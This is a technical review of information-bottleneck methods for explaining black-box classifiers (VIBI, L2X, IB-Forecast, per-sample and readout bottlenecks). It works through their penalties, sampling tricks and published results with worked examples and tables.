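$$0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.25} + 3 \times 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.25} = 0.72 - 0.27 \approx 0.45 \text{ nats}.$$

At β = 0.1, this adds 0.045 to the loss. Suppose the approximator gives the black-box model's label a probability of 0.9 when the mask shows "wonderful" and 0.6 when it shows any other word. Showing "wonderful" instead of another word then raises the log-probability by ln(0.9/0.6) ≈ 0.41. An explainer with no preference would show "wonderful" in 25% of draws, and this one shows it in 70%, so the average gain is (0.70 − 0.25) × 0.41 ≈ 0.18. That is about four times the penalty, so training will favour the preference for "wonderful".

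We can also work out the best selection probabilities for any β. Let s_j be the approximator's log-probability for the black-box model's label when only chunk j is visible. If the approximator is fixed and the explainer can output any probabilities it likes, the loss is smallest when

$$p_j(x) \propto r_j\, e^{s_j/\beta}.$$

| β | Best probability for "wonderful" | Best probability for each other word |
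|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

"Wonderful" ranks first in every row. With a uniform reference and k = 1, the penalty changes how much probability the explainer assigns to the best chunk but not which chunk is best. Since the user sees only the top chunk, the explanation would be the same for every β.

In real training, β can still affect the explanation indirectly. A larger β makes the masks more varied, so the approximator is trained more often to predict from chunks that the explainer would otherwise rarely select. The explainer also has limited size and shares its weights across all inputs, so it can't set the best probabilities for each one. But neither effect is compression in the sense of the bottleneck principle.

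The same β also penalizes certainty more on longer inputs, because the largest possible divergence for one draw is log d. Bang and colleagues' film classifier takes 15 sentences of 50 words, or 750 positions. Certainty about one position gives a divergence of 6.6 nats, which becomes a penalty of 0.66 at β = 0.1. With two classes, going from a coin toss to a perfect prediction gains only 0.69. For a digit split into 49 patches, the penalty is 0.39 and the possible gain, with ten classes, is 2.3.

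### Sampling chunks with a gradient

During training, the explainer chooses chunks at random according to its probabilities, and we use the loss to work out how to change those probabilities. Trying all 211,876 sets of patches for every image would be too slow. A general method called REINFORCE estimates the gradient from random choices alone, but the estimates are noisy. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues trained a similar explainer for text and found REINFORCE quite unstable (*An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, 2020).

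L2X and VIBI use the Gumbel-softmax trick instead. It rests on a fact about random noise. Draw a number u_j between 0 and 1 for each chunk, compute g_j = −log(−log u_j), and add it to log p_j. The chunk with the largest total is then a random draw with exactly the probabilities p_j. All the randomness is in g_j, which doesn't depend on the network. The only remaining obstacle is the step of picking the largest total, and a softmax replaces it with a smooth version:

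$$c_j = \frac{\exp\left((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} \exp\left((\log p_i + g_i)/\tau\right)}.$$

The temperature τ controls how close the result is to a real choice. Here is one draw for the four-word review, with the random numbers chosen for illustration.

| | slow | start | wonderful | acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection probability p_j | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Random number u_j | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
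| log p_j + g_j | −1.94 | −0.05 | −0.54 | −1.63 |
| Mask value at τ = 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Mask value at τ = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

This draw selects "start", which had a one in ten chance of being selected. At τ = 0.1, which Chen and colleagues used, the mask selects almost only "start". At τ = 0.7, the approximator also receives much of "wonderful". A higher temperature gives steadier gradients, but it trains the explainer to select mixtures of words, while the user wants a discrete selection.

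To select k chunks, both methods make k separate draws and keep the largest mask value that each chunk received. Separate draws can land on the same chunk, so the mask may show fewer than k chunks. With the probabilities above and k = 2, both draws pick the same word 52% of the time. *Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations* (Xie and Ermon, 2019) gives an example from L2X with the six-word review "read the book forget the movie". With k = 10, the explainer could have kept every word, but it dropped some, and the sentiment classifier's confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.52.

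Xie and Ermon's alternative adds the noise once and takes a smooth version of the top k totals, so it never selects a chunk twice. In their tests on film reviews, the selected words reproduced the review's class 91.7% of the time, up from 90.7%. With whole sentences as chunks, the figure rose from 82.9% to 83.2%.

With either way of sampling, the explainer outputs only one probability per chunk, so it can't express a rule such as "show these two patches together or not at all". For 49 patches, it has 48 free numbers to describe a distribution over 211,876 sets. If two words matter only in combination, the explainer has to give both a high probability and rely on sampling to pick them together often enough.

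### Training and use

One training step for VIBI goes as follows.

1. The black-box model classifies a batch of full inputs. It needs to do this only once for each training input, because its outputs don't change.
2. The explainer reads the same inputs and outputs a selection probability for every chunk.
3. The Gumbel-softmax step turns those probabilities into a soft mask, which multiplies the input.
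4. The approximator predicts the black-box model's output from the masked input.
5. The loss combines the approximator's error with β times the divergence, and its gradient updates both networks.

Bang and colleagues used batches of 100 digits or 50 reviews. They chose the learning rate, the temperature and β by grid search, keeping the values with the best fidelity on held-out data. willisk's version can also start from a model trained with β = 0 and add the penalty afterwards. This may help because an untrained approximator provides no training signal for favoring one chunk over another, while the penalty pushes the explainer toward a uniform distribution from the first step.

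These steps don't require the black-box model's gradients, unlike the training of Dabkowski and Gal's masking network. The black-box model is also never run on masked inputs, so its behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs doesn't affect the explainer's training.

However, the loss doesn't measure whether the black-box model itself would respond to the selected chunks in the same way. The approximator may use evidence that the black-box model ignores, like the bear in the snow example. It can also learn from which chunks are visible, which makes encoding possible.

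TimeX++, the explainer in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), instead uses a generator network to turn the masked series into a complete one that resembles the training data. The black-box classifier then classifies the completed series. This method still uses the black-box model's predictions, but the result also depends on how the generator fills the gaps.

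To explain a new input, VIBI runs only the explainer, without noise or sampling. The explainer outputs its d probabilities in a single forward pass, and the k chunks with the highest probabilities are the explanation. The approximator is needed only to measure fidelity.

### The bound on I(x;t)

The penalty in this loss is a poor substitute for I(x;t), the quantity it replaces. For every explainer, I(x;t) is at most H(x), because t can't carry more information about x than x itself contains. Bang and colleagues' bound, I(x;z) + H(x), is looser than this by I(x;z), the term that training is meant to reduce. Even if the penalty falls to zero, the bound only guarantees that I(x;t) ≤ H(x), which is true without any training.

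The last step of the derivation introduces the slack by replacing H(x|z) with H(x). Before that step, I(x;z) + H(x|z) equals H(x), so any reduction in I(x;z) would raise H(x|z) by the same amount and there would be nothing to minimise.

Reducing the penalty can even increase I(x;t). Suppose every review has four words. One is a sentiment word, "wonderful" or "awful" with equal probability, and it is equally likely to be in any of the four positions. The other three are unrelated words with 5.67 bits of entropy each. A whole review then carries 20 bits, with 2 for the position, 1 for the sentiment and 17 for the other words. Here are two explainers that each show one word.

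| | Always shows the sentiment word | Shows a word at random |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty with a uniform reference | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Bang and colleagues' bound on I(x;t) | 22 bits | 20 bits |
| Actual I(x;t) | 3 bits | 5.3 bits |

The explainer that always finds the sentiment word reveals 3 bits of information, the word's position and which of the two sentiment words it is. The random explainer usually shows one of the unrelated words, which carry more information about the review and none about its sentiment. The first explainer is better by both criteria of the bottleneck principle, but VIBI gives it a higher penalty.

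What the penalty does limit is the information in the mask. If t shows which chunks are hidden, then

$$I(x;t) = I(x;z) + I(x;t \mid z),$$

where I(x;z) is what the choice of positions reveals about the input and I(x;t|z) is what the visible content adds. The penalty is an upper bound on I(x;z) and doesn't involve the content at all. Limiting I(x;z) might be useful against encoding, in which the choice of positions gives away the answer, but it is a different goal from keeping the explanation brief.

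Alemi and colleagues' method doesn't have this problem because it compares the distribution of the representation itself, p(t|x), with a reference r(t). Their penalty is therefore an upper bound on I(x;t) with no added constant. Bang and colleagues explain that they used I(x;z) to bound I(x;t) because their t is a product of the mask and the input.

### Penalties on size and content

Paranjape and colleagues worked with the same kind of masked input and derived the missing content term. Their explainer decides separately for each sentence j whether to keep it, with probability θ_j(x), and their reference distribution keeps each sentence with a fixed probability π. Applying the divergence to the masked sentence t_j, not only to its mask value z_j, gives

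$$D_{KL}(p(t_j \mid x)\,\|\,r(t_j)) = D_{KL}(p(z_j \mid x)\,\|\,r(z_j)) - \theta_j(x)\log p(x_j).$$

The extra term adds a penalty of −log p(x_j) for each visible sentence, where p(x_j) is the sentence's probability, so the penalty is larger for unusual sentences than for common ones. Paranjape and colleagues drop this term, arguing that it is constant on average if the explainer's choices are uncorrelated with how unusual the content is. That assumption seems doubtful, because an explainer is meant to pick out telling passages, and these may well be unusual.

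They are open about a consequence. A mask that keeps every sentence is independent of the input, so it reveals nothing through its choice of positions, but it leaves the whole text visible. Their remedy is to set π low. Their penalty for one sentence can be rewritten as

$$D_{KL}(p(z_j \mid x)\,\|\,r(z_j)) = \theta_j \log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} - H(\theta_j) - \log(1-\pi).$$

With π = 0.1, the penalty is 2.30 nats for keeping a sentence for certain and 0.11 for hiding it, so it favours short explanations. The user can control their length by changing π. When Paranjape and colleagues set π to 0.20, 0.25 and 0.40 on three tasks, their explainer kept 21%, 26% and 42% of the sentences on average.

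VIBI shows at most k chunks of the input whatever its penalty does, so the user controls the explanation's length directly through k. Some researchers object that VIBI can't guarantee an explanation shorter than the input because it has no sparse reference distribution. They are right that the penalty doesn't guarantee this, but they overlook the limit set by k.

TimeX++ still uses a penalty on the mask in 2026. Zheng and colleagues replace I(x;t) with the same kind of divergence, which they say is meant to make the mask sparse and deterministic. For feature attribution, however, they set the reference probability to 0.5 by default. The size term in the formula above is then θ_j log 1 = 0, leaving log 2 − H(θ_j). This is smallest when every time point has a 50% chance of staying visible, so the penalty favours masks that are neither sparse nor deterministic. Any sparsity must come from other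 parts of the method or from the training. For counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change to get a different prediction, they use 0.1, and the penalty then favours small masks.

### Can the penalty remove redundant words?

Bang and colleagues argue that the compression term favours varied explanations, which a limit on size cannot do. They imagine a film review in which "great" occurs many times, and compare the explanation "great, great" with one of the same length, "great, thought provoking". They reason that "great, great" has higher mutual information with the review because the word occurs so often, so the compression term should favour the other explanation. The 2021 version of their paper repeats the argument. They don't test it in an experiment, so what follows is an analysis of the formulas.

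Minimising the true I(x;t) would probably favour "great, great", because repetition makes an explanation less informative about the input. If an explainer is deterministic, an explanation it gives for a fraction f of reviews carries −log₂ f bits about the review. Suppose it gives "great, great" for half the reviews and "great, thought provoking" for one in twenty. The repeated word then carries 1 bit and the varied explanation 4.3 bits, because the varied one narrows down which review it came from. The content term that Paranjape and colleagues drop has the same tendency, since it penalises common words less than rare ones.

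VIBI's actual penalty doesn't account for the repetition, because it depends only on the probability of selecting each position. If the explainer divides its probability equally between two positions in a five-word review, the penalty is ln 5 − ln 2 = 0.92 nats, whether the two words are identical, similar or unrelated.

In the case that Bang and colleagues describe, the penalty can even favour the repeated word. Suppose a review has 100 words, with "great" in ten positions and "thought-provoking" in one. If an explainer spreads its probability evenly over the ten "great"s, the penalty is ln(100/10) = 2.30 nats per draw. To show both words, it could put half its probability on "thought-provoking" and spread the other half over the "great"s, but the penalty would then be 2.76 nats. The penalty is lower for "great" alone because the ten copies let the explainer spread its probability without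 changing what the user reads. With two draws and β = 0.1, the weighted penalties differ by about 0.09.

The prediction term can still make up that difference. Only two words can be shown, so a second "great" takes a place that another word could fill. If "thought-provoking" helps the approximator predict the black-box model's output more than a second "great" does, the prediction term favours it. But L2X has the same prediction term and the same word limit, so this effect is already present at β = 0.

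## Does the compression term improve the explanations?

VIBI with β = 0 is L2X, so comparing the two should show what the compression term contributes. Bang and colleagues reported gains from compression in 2019, but their scores vary so much between settings that the gains may be due to chance variation in training. In a later test on other text classifiers, L2X did better than VIBI. Penalties that control how much of the input stays visible have a clearer effect, but that effect comes from the size of the visible part and not necessarily from how much information it carries.

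### Three black-box models

Bang and colleagues applied VIBI to three black-box models. The first is an LSTM that labels IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 87% accuracy, and the second is a small convolutional network that classifies handwritten MNIST digits with 97% accuracy. The third predicts whether a T-cell receptor, a protein on the surface of an immune cell, will bind to a given epitope, a short piece of protein that a tumour cell may display.

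The binding model found 79% of the true binding pairs in VDJdb, the database it was trained on, but only 40% in a second database, IEDB. Bang and colleagues wanted to know which of its predictions on new receptors to trust. They looked for pairs of receptors, one from each database, that bind to the same epitope and for which VIBI had selected the same amino acids in the same positions. The model gave higher scores to IEDB receptors that had such a match, and they conclude that a user can safely accept a positive prediction for a receptor with a match.

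The test can't support that rule because the IEDB data contain only pairs that really bind, so every positive prediction is correct, with or without a match. Checking the rule would require pairs that don't bind. The test also didn't include L2X, so the result can't show whether compression improves the explanations.

### Soft masks and hard masks

For the films and the digits, Bang and colleagues measured how often the approximator's class agreed with the black-box model's. For approximator fidelity, they drew 12 random soft masks per input, ran the approximator on each and averaged the predictions. For rationale fidelity, they kept the k chunks with the highest probabilities, set the rest to zero and ran the approximator once. These are some of the results, in per cent:

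| Visible chunks | Approximator fidelity, L2X | Approximator fidelity, VIBI | Rationale fidelity, L2X | Rationale fidelity, VIBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, 1 sentence | 87.6 | 87.7 | 72.7 | 73.1 |
| IMDB, 5 words | 73.8 | 74.4 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| IMDB, 3 five-word phrases | 83.3 | 83.5 | 69.4 | 66.0 |
| MNIST, 4 patches of 4 × 4 pixels | 95.3 | 94.8 | 65.0 | 77.5 |
| MNIST, 10 patches of 4 × 4 pixels | 96.5 | 96.7 | 83.5 | 93.3 |

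The methods have similar approximator fidelity. VIBI has the highest rationale fidelity in nine of the ten settings in the main comparison and trails only on the five-word phrases.

L2X's score drops from 95.3% on approximator fidelity to 65.0% on rationale fidelity, so approximator fidelity is a poor measure of how well the four patches a user would see support the prediction. A soft mask leaves faint copies of the other patches, and 12 random draws can emphasise different ones, so the averaged prediction may use far more than four. Rationale fidelity avoids both problems, though its hard masks introduce a smaller one because the approximator was trained on soft masks.

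### Is the gain from compression?

If compression caused VIBI's lead, rationale fidelity should change in some orderly way as β grows. Bang and colleagues give the full results in a supplement. For 4 × 4 patches on MNIST they are:

| Patches shown | β = 0 (L2X) | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 65.0 | 77.5 | 71.7 | 68.2 | 68.1 |
| 6 | 51.1 | 85.8 | 70.6 | 70.1 | 70.8 | 69.0 | 73.0 |
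| 10 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 82.4 | 93.3 | 87.5 | 85.4 | 78.2 |
| 20 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 81.5 | 93.4 | 92.9 | 94.6 | 94.3 |

The main comparison uses β = 0.1, which gives the highest score in the rows for 4 and 10 patches. The row for 6 patches is the strangest, because L2X does worse with six patches than with four, although six patches can include the best four. Setting β to 0.001 then raises the six-patch score by almost 35 points. With 49 patches and a uniform reference, the penalty at that setting is at most 0.001 × ln 49, or about 0.004 nats per draw, which is surely too small to have such an effect. Differences between training runs are a more likely cause.

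On the five-word phrases, VIBI scores between 66.0% and 66.2% for every penalty weight β from 0.001 to 100, while L2X scores 69.4%. Making the penalty 100,000 times stronger barely changes VIBI's score, so the strength of compression can't explain that gap either.

The reported margins of error, mostly 0.8 or 0.9 points for rationale fidelity, don't help because they leave out the variation between training runs. They are about what we would expect from the limited number of test inputs alone. Bang and colleagues trained each method three times and reported the best run, which favours whichever method varies more. Choosing β by validation fidelity also gave VIBI one more setting to tune than L2X. The penalty may still be useful. It might well make training more reliable by spreading out the selection probabilities, but that would be a benefit to optimisation, and they would have needed averages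 over many runs to demonstrate it.

### What people inferred from the words

Bang and colleagues also showed people the explanations. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw five words from a review that the LSTM had classified correctly, and judged the review positive, negative or neutral. VIBI's words led them to the LSTM's answer in 44.7% of cases, against 35.6% for L2X. The supplement also counts the other answers:

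| Source of the five words | Same as the LSTM | Opposite | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIBI | 44.7% | 33.1% | 22.3% |
| L2X | 35.6% | 18.8% | 45.6% |
| Gradient saliency | 34.2% | 23.6% | 42.2% |
| LIME | 33.8% | 17.4% | 48.8% |

Workers also chose the wrong answer more often with VIBI's words than with any other method's. Among the workers who chose a side, 57% agreed with the LSTM after seeing VIBI's words and 65% after seeing L2X's. So VIBI's words sound more emotional but were less useful for guessing the LSTM's prediction.

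For the digits, 16 graduate students rated from 0 to 5 how well the highlighted patches captured the digit's key characteristics. VIBI averaged 3.53 and L2X averaged 1.94. Gradient saliency, which scores pixels by how sensitive the output is to them, averaged 3.45. VIBI's lead over L2X is large, but the students judged whether the patches looked right for the digit, and a classifier may use patches that look wrong.

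### Tests by other groups

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation*, used a stricter measure. They kept the ten selected words, masked the others, and ran the black-box model itself, so the approximator had no part in the score. These are the percentages of texts on which the model's class stayed the same:

| Black-box model's task | L2X | VIBI |
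|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of IMDB reviews | 84.8 | 56.8 |
| Hate speech in social media posts | 75.3 | 67.3 |
| Topic of news articles | 90.1 | 66.6 |

Vo and colleagues were promoting their own method, which beat both, but they had no obvious reason to favour L2X over VIBI. On the film reviews, VIBI's words were nearly useless. Its 56.8% is not far above the 50% expected by chance with two classes, and removing the ten words hardly changed the model's confidence. Nearly a third of VIBI's words were stopwords, such as "the", or punctuation, compared with an eighth of L2X's.

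VIBI's score on the film reviews stayed between 55.2% and 56.8% across six values of β from 0.1 to 2.0, each tested at three temperatures. Even 0.1 may have been too high for long reviews, so that the explainer spread its choices widely. Smaller values would have tested this. A fault in the training setup could also produce such a flat result.

The same experiment bears on the claim that compression discourages redundant words like "great, great". Vo and colleagues grouped the duplicate or related words in each set of ten. VIBI's words formed 3.9 groups on average and L2X's formed 2.5, so VIBI's were more varied. But the number of groups stayed between 3.8 and 3.9 for every β they tried, and an explainer that picks many stopwords will look varied anyway.

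VIBI also does worse on harder images. In tests for *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020), it matched the class the black-box model predicted for 95.8% of MNIST digits but only 64.2% of the small colour photographs in CIFAR10. The tests did not compare VIBI with L2X, so any part of the method could be the cause.

### Is it compression or just a limit on size?

Paranjape and colleagues came closer to isolating the divergence penalty. They trained the same kind of text classifier, which selects sentences and predicts the true label from them, with three different objectives. One had no penalty on the mask. One charged for each selected sentence beyond a target share. The third used the divergence penalty, with π as the target share. At test time, every version showed the same share of sentences, and the scores are averages over five training runs:

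| Task | No penalty | Size penalty with a target | Divergence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking facts (FEVER) | 82.8 | 83.3 | 84.7 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 60.1 | 61.7 | 62.1 |
| Film reviews | 78.2 | 81.8 | 84.0 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 62.5 | 63.7 | 65.2 |
| Results of medical trials | 43.0 | 44.7 | 46.3 |

The numbers are F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on the task. The gains are modest but appear on all five tasks.

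Some of the divergence penalty's gain probably comes from keeping closer to the target length. On BoolQ, the target was 20% of sentences. The explainer trained with the divergence penalty kept 22%, while the one trained with the size penalty kept only 4%, so the latter's classifier had to handle far more text at test time than in training. On the film reviews, both explainers were close to the 40% target, but the divergence penalty still scored 2.2 points higher. Paranjape and colleagues suggest that the divergence penalty lets the length vary more between texts, which fits their measurements.

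The divergence penalty was also easier to tune. The researchers fixed its weight, β, at 1 because the results were not very sensitive to it, whereas the size penalty needed a search over weights from 0.0001 to 1. But π had to stay fixed, because when training also adjusted π, the explainer kept 98% of the film reviews' text, and the researchers had to add a penalty on π to reduce this to 45%.

This is decent evidence for using a divergence to control length, but it doesn't test fidelity to an existing black-box model, because the classifier learned together with the explainer.

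### A forecaster with the mask built in

*Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also trains the mask and the predictor together. Its model, IB-Forecast, predicts several series at once, such as the oil temperature of an electricity transformer and six measures of its load.

1. It takes the last 96 readings of each series, removes their average and scale, and subtracts a learned daily profile. What remains is how this particular window departs from routine.
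2. It cuts each series into patches of 12 readings. With seven series, this makes 56 chunks.
3. A gate network reads all the chunks and gives each one a probability p_i of staying visible. In training, the model draws a 0 or 1 for each chunk. In use, it keeps the chunks with p_i above ½.
4. A second network forecasts from the visible chunks, and the model then adds back the daily profile, scale and average.

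Hiding a chunk therefore amounts to assuming that the series followed its usual pattern for those 12 readings, which is a more realistic filler than zeros in the raw data. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\hat{y} - y\|^2 + \beta \sum_i D_{KL}(\text{Bern}(p_i)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\pi)) + \lambda_b(\bar{p} - \rho)^2 + \lambda_{tv} TV(m),$$

where y is the true future, ŷ is the forecast and Bern(p) is a coin that lands on 1 with probability p. The third term pulls the average probability p̄ towards a budget ρ that the user picks, usually 0.2. The last term favours selections that are continuous in time.

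The restriction reduces accuracy only slightly on most data. Averaged over five datasets, the mean squared error was 0.344, against 0.343 for TQNet, a strong forecaster with no mask. On a traffic dataset with 862 series, the error was 9% higher than TQNet's. Zheng and colleagues also trained models with budgets from 0.05 to 0.5. On one of the transformer datasets, using 3% of the input raised the error by about 6%, and using half of it removed the difference. On another, the model masked the entire input when the budget was 0.1 or less.

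Fidelity is how far the forecast moves when the selected chunks are removed, minus how far it moves when only those chunks are kept. Both shifts are first divided by the shift from removing everything. IB-Forecast's masks scored 0.950, 0.923 and 0.848 on three datasets. Occlusion, which hides one chunk at a time, scored 0.820, 0.637 and 0.703 on the same forecasters.

This test suits the built-in mask, since the forecaster already works from the selected chunks alone. Yet keeping only those chunks moved the forecast by between 7% and 13% of the full shift, whereas it would have stayed the same if the hidden chunks had no influence. The likely reason is that the gate network reads every chunk, so resetting the hidden ones changes which gates open. Zheng and colleagues write that the architecture prevents excluded chunks from influencing the forecast, but this holds only for a fixed mask. The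 choice of mask could still encode information about the excluded chunks.

They also plot fidelity against the time each explanation takes. IB-Forecast produces its mask while making the forecast, so the explanation takes no extra time. By their timings, gradient saliency took as long as about 2.5 forward passes, occlusion 46, Integrated Gradients 91 and its variant TIMING 148. All four scored lower than IB-Forecast, by 0.13 to 0.37. Two methods that optimised a mask for each batch took 500 steps and scored more than 0.5 lower. IB-Forecast is faster because its gate network is trained in advance, so any amortised explainer would have the same advantage, with or without a compression term. The plot leaves out training time, and IB-Forecast can't explain an existing forecaster.

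They removed parts of the model one at a time, and the results suggest that the budget term is mainly what keeps the masks small. Without it, every gate opened, even with the divergence penalty still in the loss. This makes sense because the settings they list for real data have π = 0.5, which, as in TimeX++, doesn't favour small masks. They never removed the divergence penalty alone. Replacing the hard gates with soft ones lowered the fidelity score from 0.96 to 0.62, which also suggests that a soft mask can let a lot of information through.

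### The decoy test

The strongest evidence for β in Zheng and colleagues' study comes from artificial data. They planted a six-step bump in about half of the series and made the future depend on it, then added a weaker, noisier copy elsewhere in the same series. The copy helps predict the future but adds nothing once the model has seen the original, so a good explanation should leave it out.

Zheng and colleagues scored each explanation by the chance that a random time point from the real bump ranks above a random point from anywhere else, so guessing scores 0.5. With β = 0.1 and π = 0.05, IB-Forecast scored 0.878, compared with 0.827 for occlusion and 0.815 for PatchDecomp, a forecaster that adds up contributions from all patches. With β = 0.02, IB-Forecast's score fell to between 0.09 and 0.36. They interpret this as the model selecting the decoy, and conclude that the objective controls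 whether the model excludes misleading signals.

That explanation doesn't seem to account for scores this low. The real bumps cover about 3% of the time points, and the decoys presumably cover a similar share. A model that selected every decoy and treated the real bumps as ordinary background would still score about 0.48. A score of 0.09 means the real bump ranked below most of the background too. Perhaps the model learned to close its gates where the bump was, signalling it through the mask. β clearly mattered here, but the test doesn't show that a larger β specifically removes decoys.

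The good result at β = 0.1 also doesn't separate the effect of compression from the effect of penalizing size. With π as low as 0.05, the penalty is mostly a fixed amount per visible chunk, whatever the chunk contains, so a plain size penalty might have worked as well. Most of the models for real data used β = 0.02 and π = 0.5, so this result isn't evidence that their explanations are good.

### Choosing β

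In theory, β should let the user move smoothly between short explanations and complete ones. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, prove that this fails when the input fully determines y, as it does when y is a classifier's predicted class. Take a summary t that simply states the class. It carries H(y) bits about the input, all of them relevant, so its score is

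$$I(t;y) - \beta I(x;t) = (1-\beta)H(y).$$

When the output is a deterministic function of the input, a summary that states only the class is optimal for every β between 0 and 1, so changing β doesn't trace out the trade-off. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that nearly deterministic outputs cause nearly the same problem. A masked input usually can't state the class except by encoding it, so β may still affect a real explainer, but users shouldn't expect it to adjust the trade-off smoothly.

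Setting the length of the explanation directly is better, with k in VIBI, π in Paranjape and colleagues' method or ρ in IB-Forecast. β can then be tuned by trial like other training settings. β values from one paper are of little use in another, because one loss may use cross-entropy and another squared error, and the penalty grows with the number of chunks.

For a VIBI-style explainer, a sensible search would include β = 0 and several values well below 0.1, train at least five times for each, and compare averages on held-out inputs. The comparison would use hard masks and, if the black-box model accepts masked inputs, that model itself. Artificial data with a known answer, like the decoy test, can catch failures that prediction scores miss. If no positive β beats zero by more than the variation between runs, the user may as well train L2X. Some methods avoid choosing β. *TIB* (2026), for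 example, adds up attributions along a path from a fully closed bottleneck to a fully open one.

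## Can the bottleneck be noise or a soft mask inside an existing model?

Yes, an explainer can add noise to the internal activations of a trained classifier without changing its weights. The noise levels then give an upper bound, in bits, on the information that reaches the rest of the network, which VIBI's penalty doesn't provide. The first such method either searches for the right noise levels for each image or trains a network to predict them. The search gave better explanations, and later noise-based methods have mostly kept it. LAX and TimeX++, two amortised methods from 2026, use masks instead of noise and penalise the mask, not the information it lets through.

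### Replacing activations with noise

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, put a bottleneck inside ResNet-50 and VGG-16. They chose a layer where the activations still form a grid that matches the regions of the image. For each activation r they estimated the mean μ and standard deviation σ over many images, and then replaced r with

$$z = \lambda r + (1-\lambda)\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2).$$

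At λ = 1 the activation passes through unchanged. At λ = 0 the next layer receives only noise, but this noise has the activation's usual mean and variance, so the layer's inputs stay at their usual scale.

The penalty is the KL divergence between the distribution of z for this image and a fixed reference, N(μ, σ²). Both are Gaussian, so it has a simple formula:

$$D = -\ln(1-\lambda) + \frac{1}{2}\left[(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2\frac{(r-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2} - 1\right] \text{ nats}.$$

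Suppose an activation has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 over many images. Here is the penalty, converted to bits, for an image where the activation is 3 and for one where it is 1.

| λ | Distribution of z when r = 3 | Penalty when r = 3 | Penalty when r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | mean 2, standard deviation 0.5 | 1.18 bits | 0.46 bits |
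| 0.9 | mean 2.8, standard deviation 0.1 | 4.95 bits | 2.61 bits |

The penalty rises as the noise shrinks and is higher for the unusual value. VIBI's penalty depends only on which positions the explainer selects, so it would be the same for both images.

The full loss is the classifier's cross-entropy on the noisy activations plus β times the sum of D over all activations. The sum is large, so Schulz and colleagues express β as a multiple of 1/k, where k is the number of activations. The ResNet-50 layer they used for the search has 28 × 28 locations and 512 channels, so k is about 401,000. Their preferred setting, β = 10/k, is therefore about 0.000025, and the weighted penalty is ten times the average information per activation. After the search, that average was 0.098, so the penalty was 0.98. A uniform guess among ImageNet's 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of 6.9, so keeping a little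 information can lower the total loss, but keeping a lot would raise it. At β = 1000/k, noise replaced all the activations and the map was uniform.

Schulz and colleagues draw a heatmap by adding up D over the channels at each location and enlarging the grid to the size of the image. In one VGG-16 example, the faces of some monkeys received up to 3 bits per pixel, while a nearby tree received almost none.

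### What zero bits means

The penalty, averaged over images, is an upper bound on the information that z carries about the original activations. Unlike Bang and colleagues' bound for VIBI, it has no added constant. It also includes any information conveyed by the choice of λ, because λ affects the distribution of z. The bound is too high in practice because the reference treats nearby activations as independent when they are correlated, so the bound counts their shared information more than once.

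Schulz and colleagues say this guarantees that a region with zero bits isn't necessary for the prediction. This is true only in the sense that the classifier can reach the same class with that region replaced by noise. As they acknowledge, it may still use the region when there is no noise. For example, in a photograph of two similar dogs, either dog may be enough for the prediction. The search can then keep one and give the other zero bits, even if the classifier normally relies on both.

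### Searching for the noise or predicting it

The per-sample bottleneck finds the noise levels for one image by gradient descent. It starts with λ at about 0.993 everywhere, so almost everything passes, and takes 10 steps. Each step uses 10 copies of the image with different noise, so one explanation requires running the model forwards and backwards on 100 copies. Schulz and colleagues also blur the mask during the search, because otherwise it overfits to a grid pattern that arises when layers of the classifier skip parts of their input.

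The readout bottleneck is the amortised version. The classifier first processes the image without noise. A small readout network then takes the classifier's activations from several depths, including the final layer, resizes them to a common grid, and predicts λ at each location. During training, the classifier runs again with the predicted noise, and the loss updates the readout network while the classifier stays fixed. After training, producing a heatmap requires only the first pass and the readout network.

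Schulz and colleagues compared both versions with older methods on ImageNet. For the degradation score, they replaced 8 × 8 pixel tiles with a constant value, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse. The score is the area between the two curves, so higher is better. For the box score, they took a hand-drawn box of n pixels and counted how many of the n highest-scoring pixels fell inside it.

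| Method | ResNet-50 degradation | VGG-16 degradation | ResNet-50 box | VGG-16 box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-sample bottleneck | 0.572 | 0.582 | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| Readout bottleneck | 0.536 | 0.490 | 0.484 | 0.437 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.555 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.510 | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| Hiding one 14 × 14 patch at a time | 0.228 | 0.402 | 0.341 | 0.358 |

The per-sample version was best in three of the four columns and narrowly lost to Guided Grad-CAM in the fourth, ResNet-50 with larger tiles. The readout version was about as good as Grad-CAM, which needs no training. The comparison did not include RISE.

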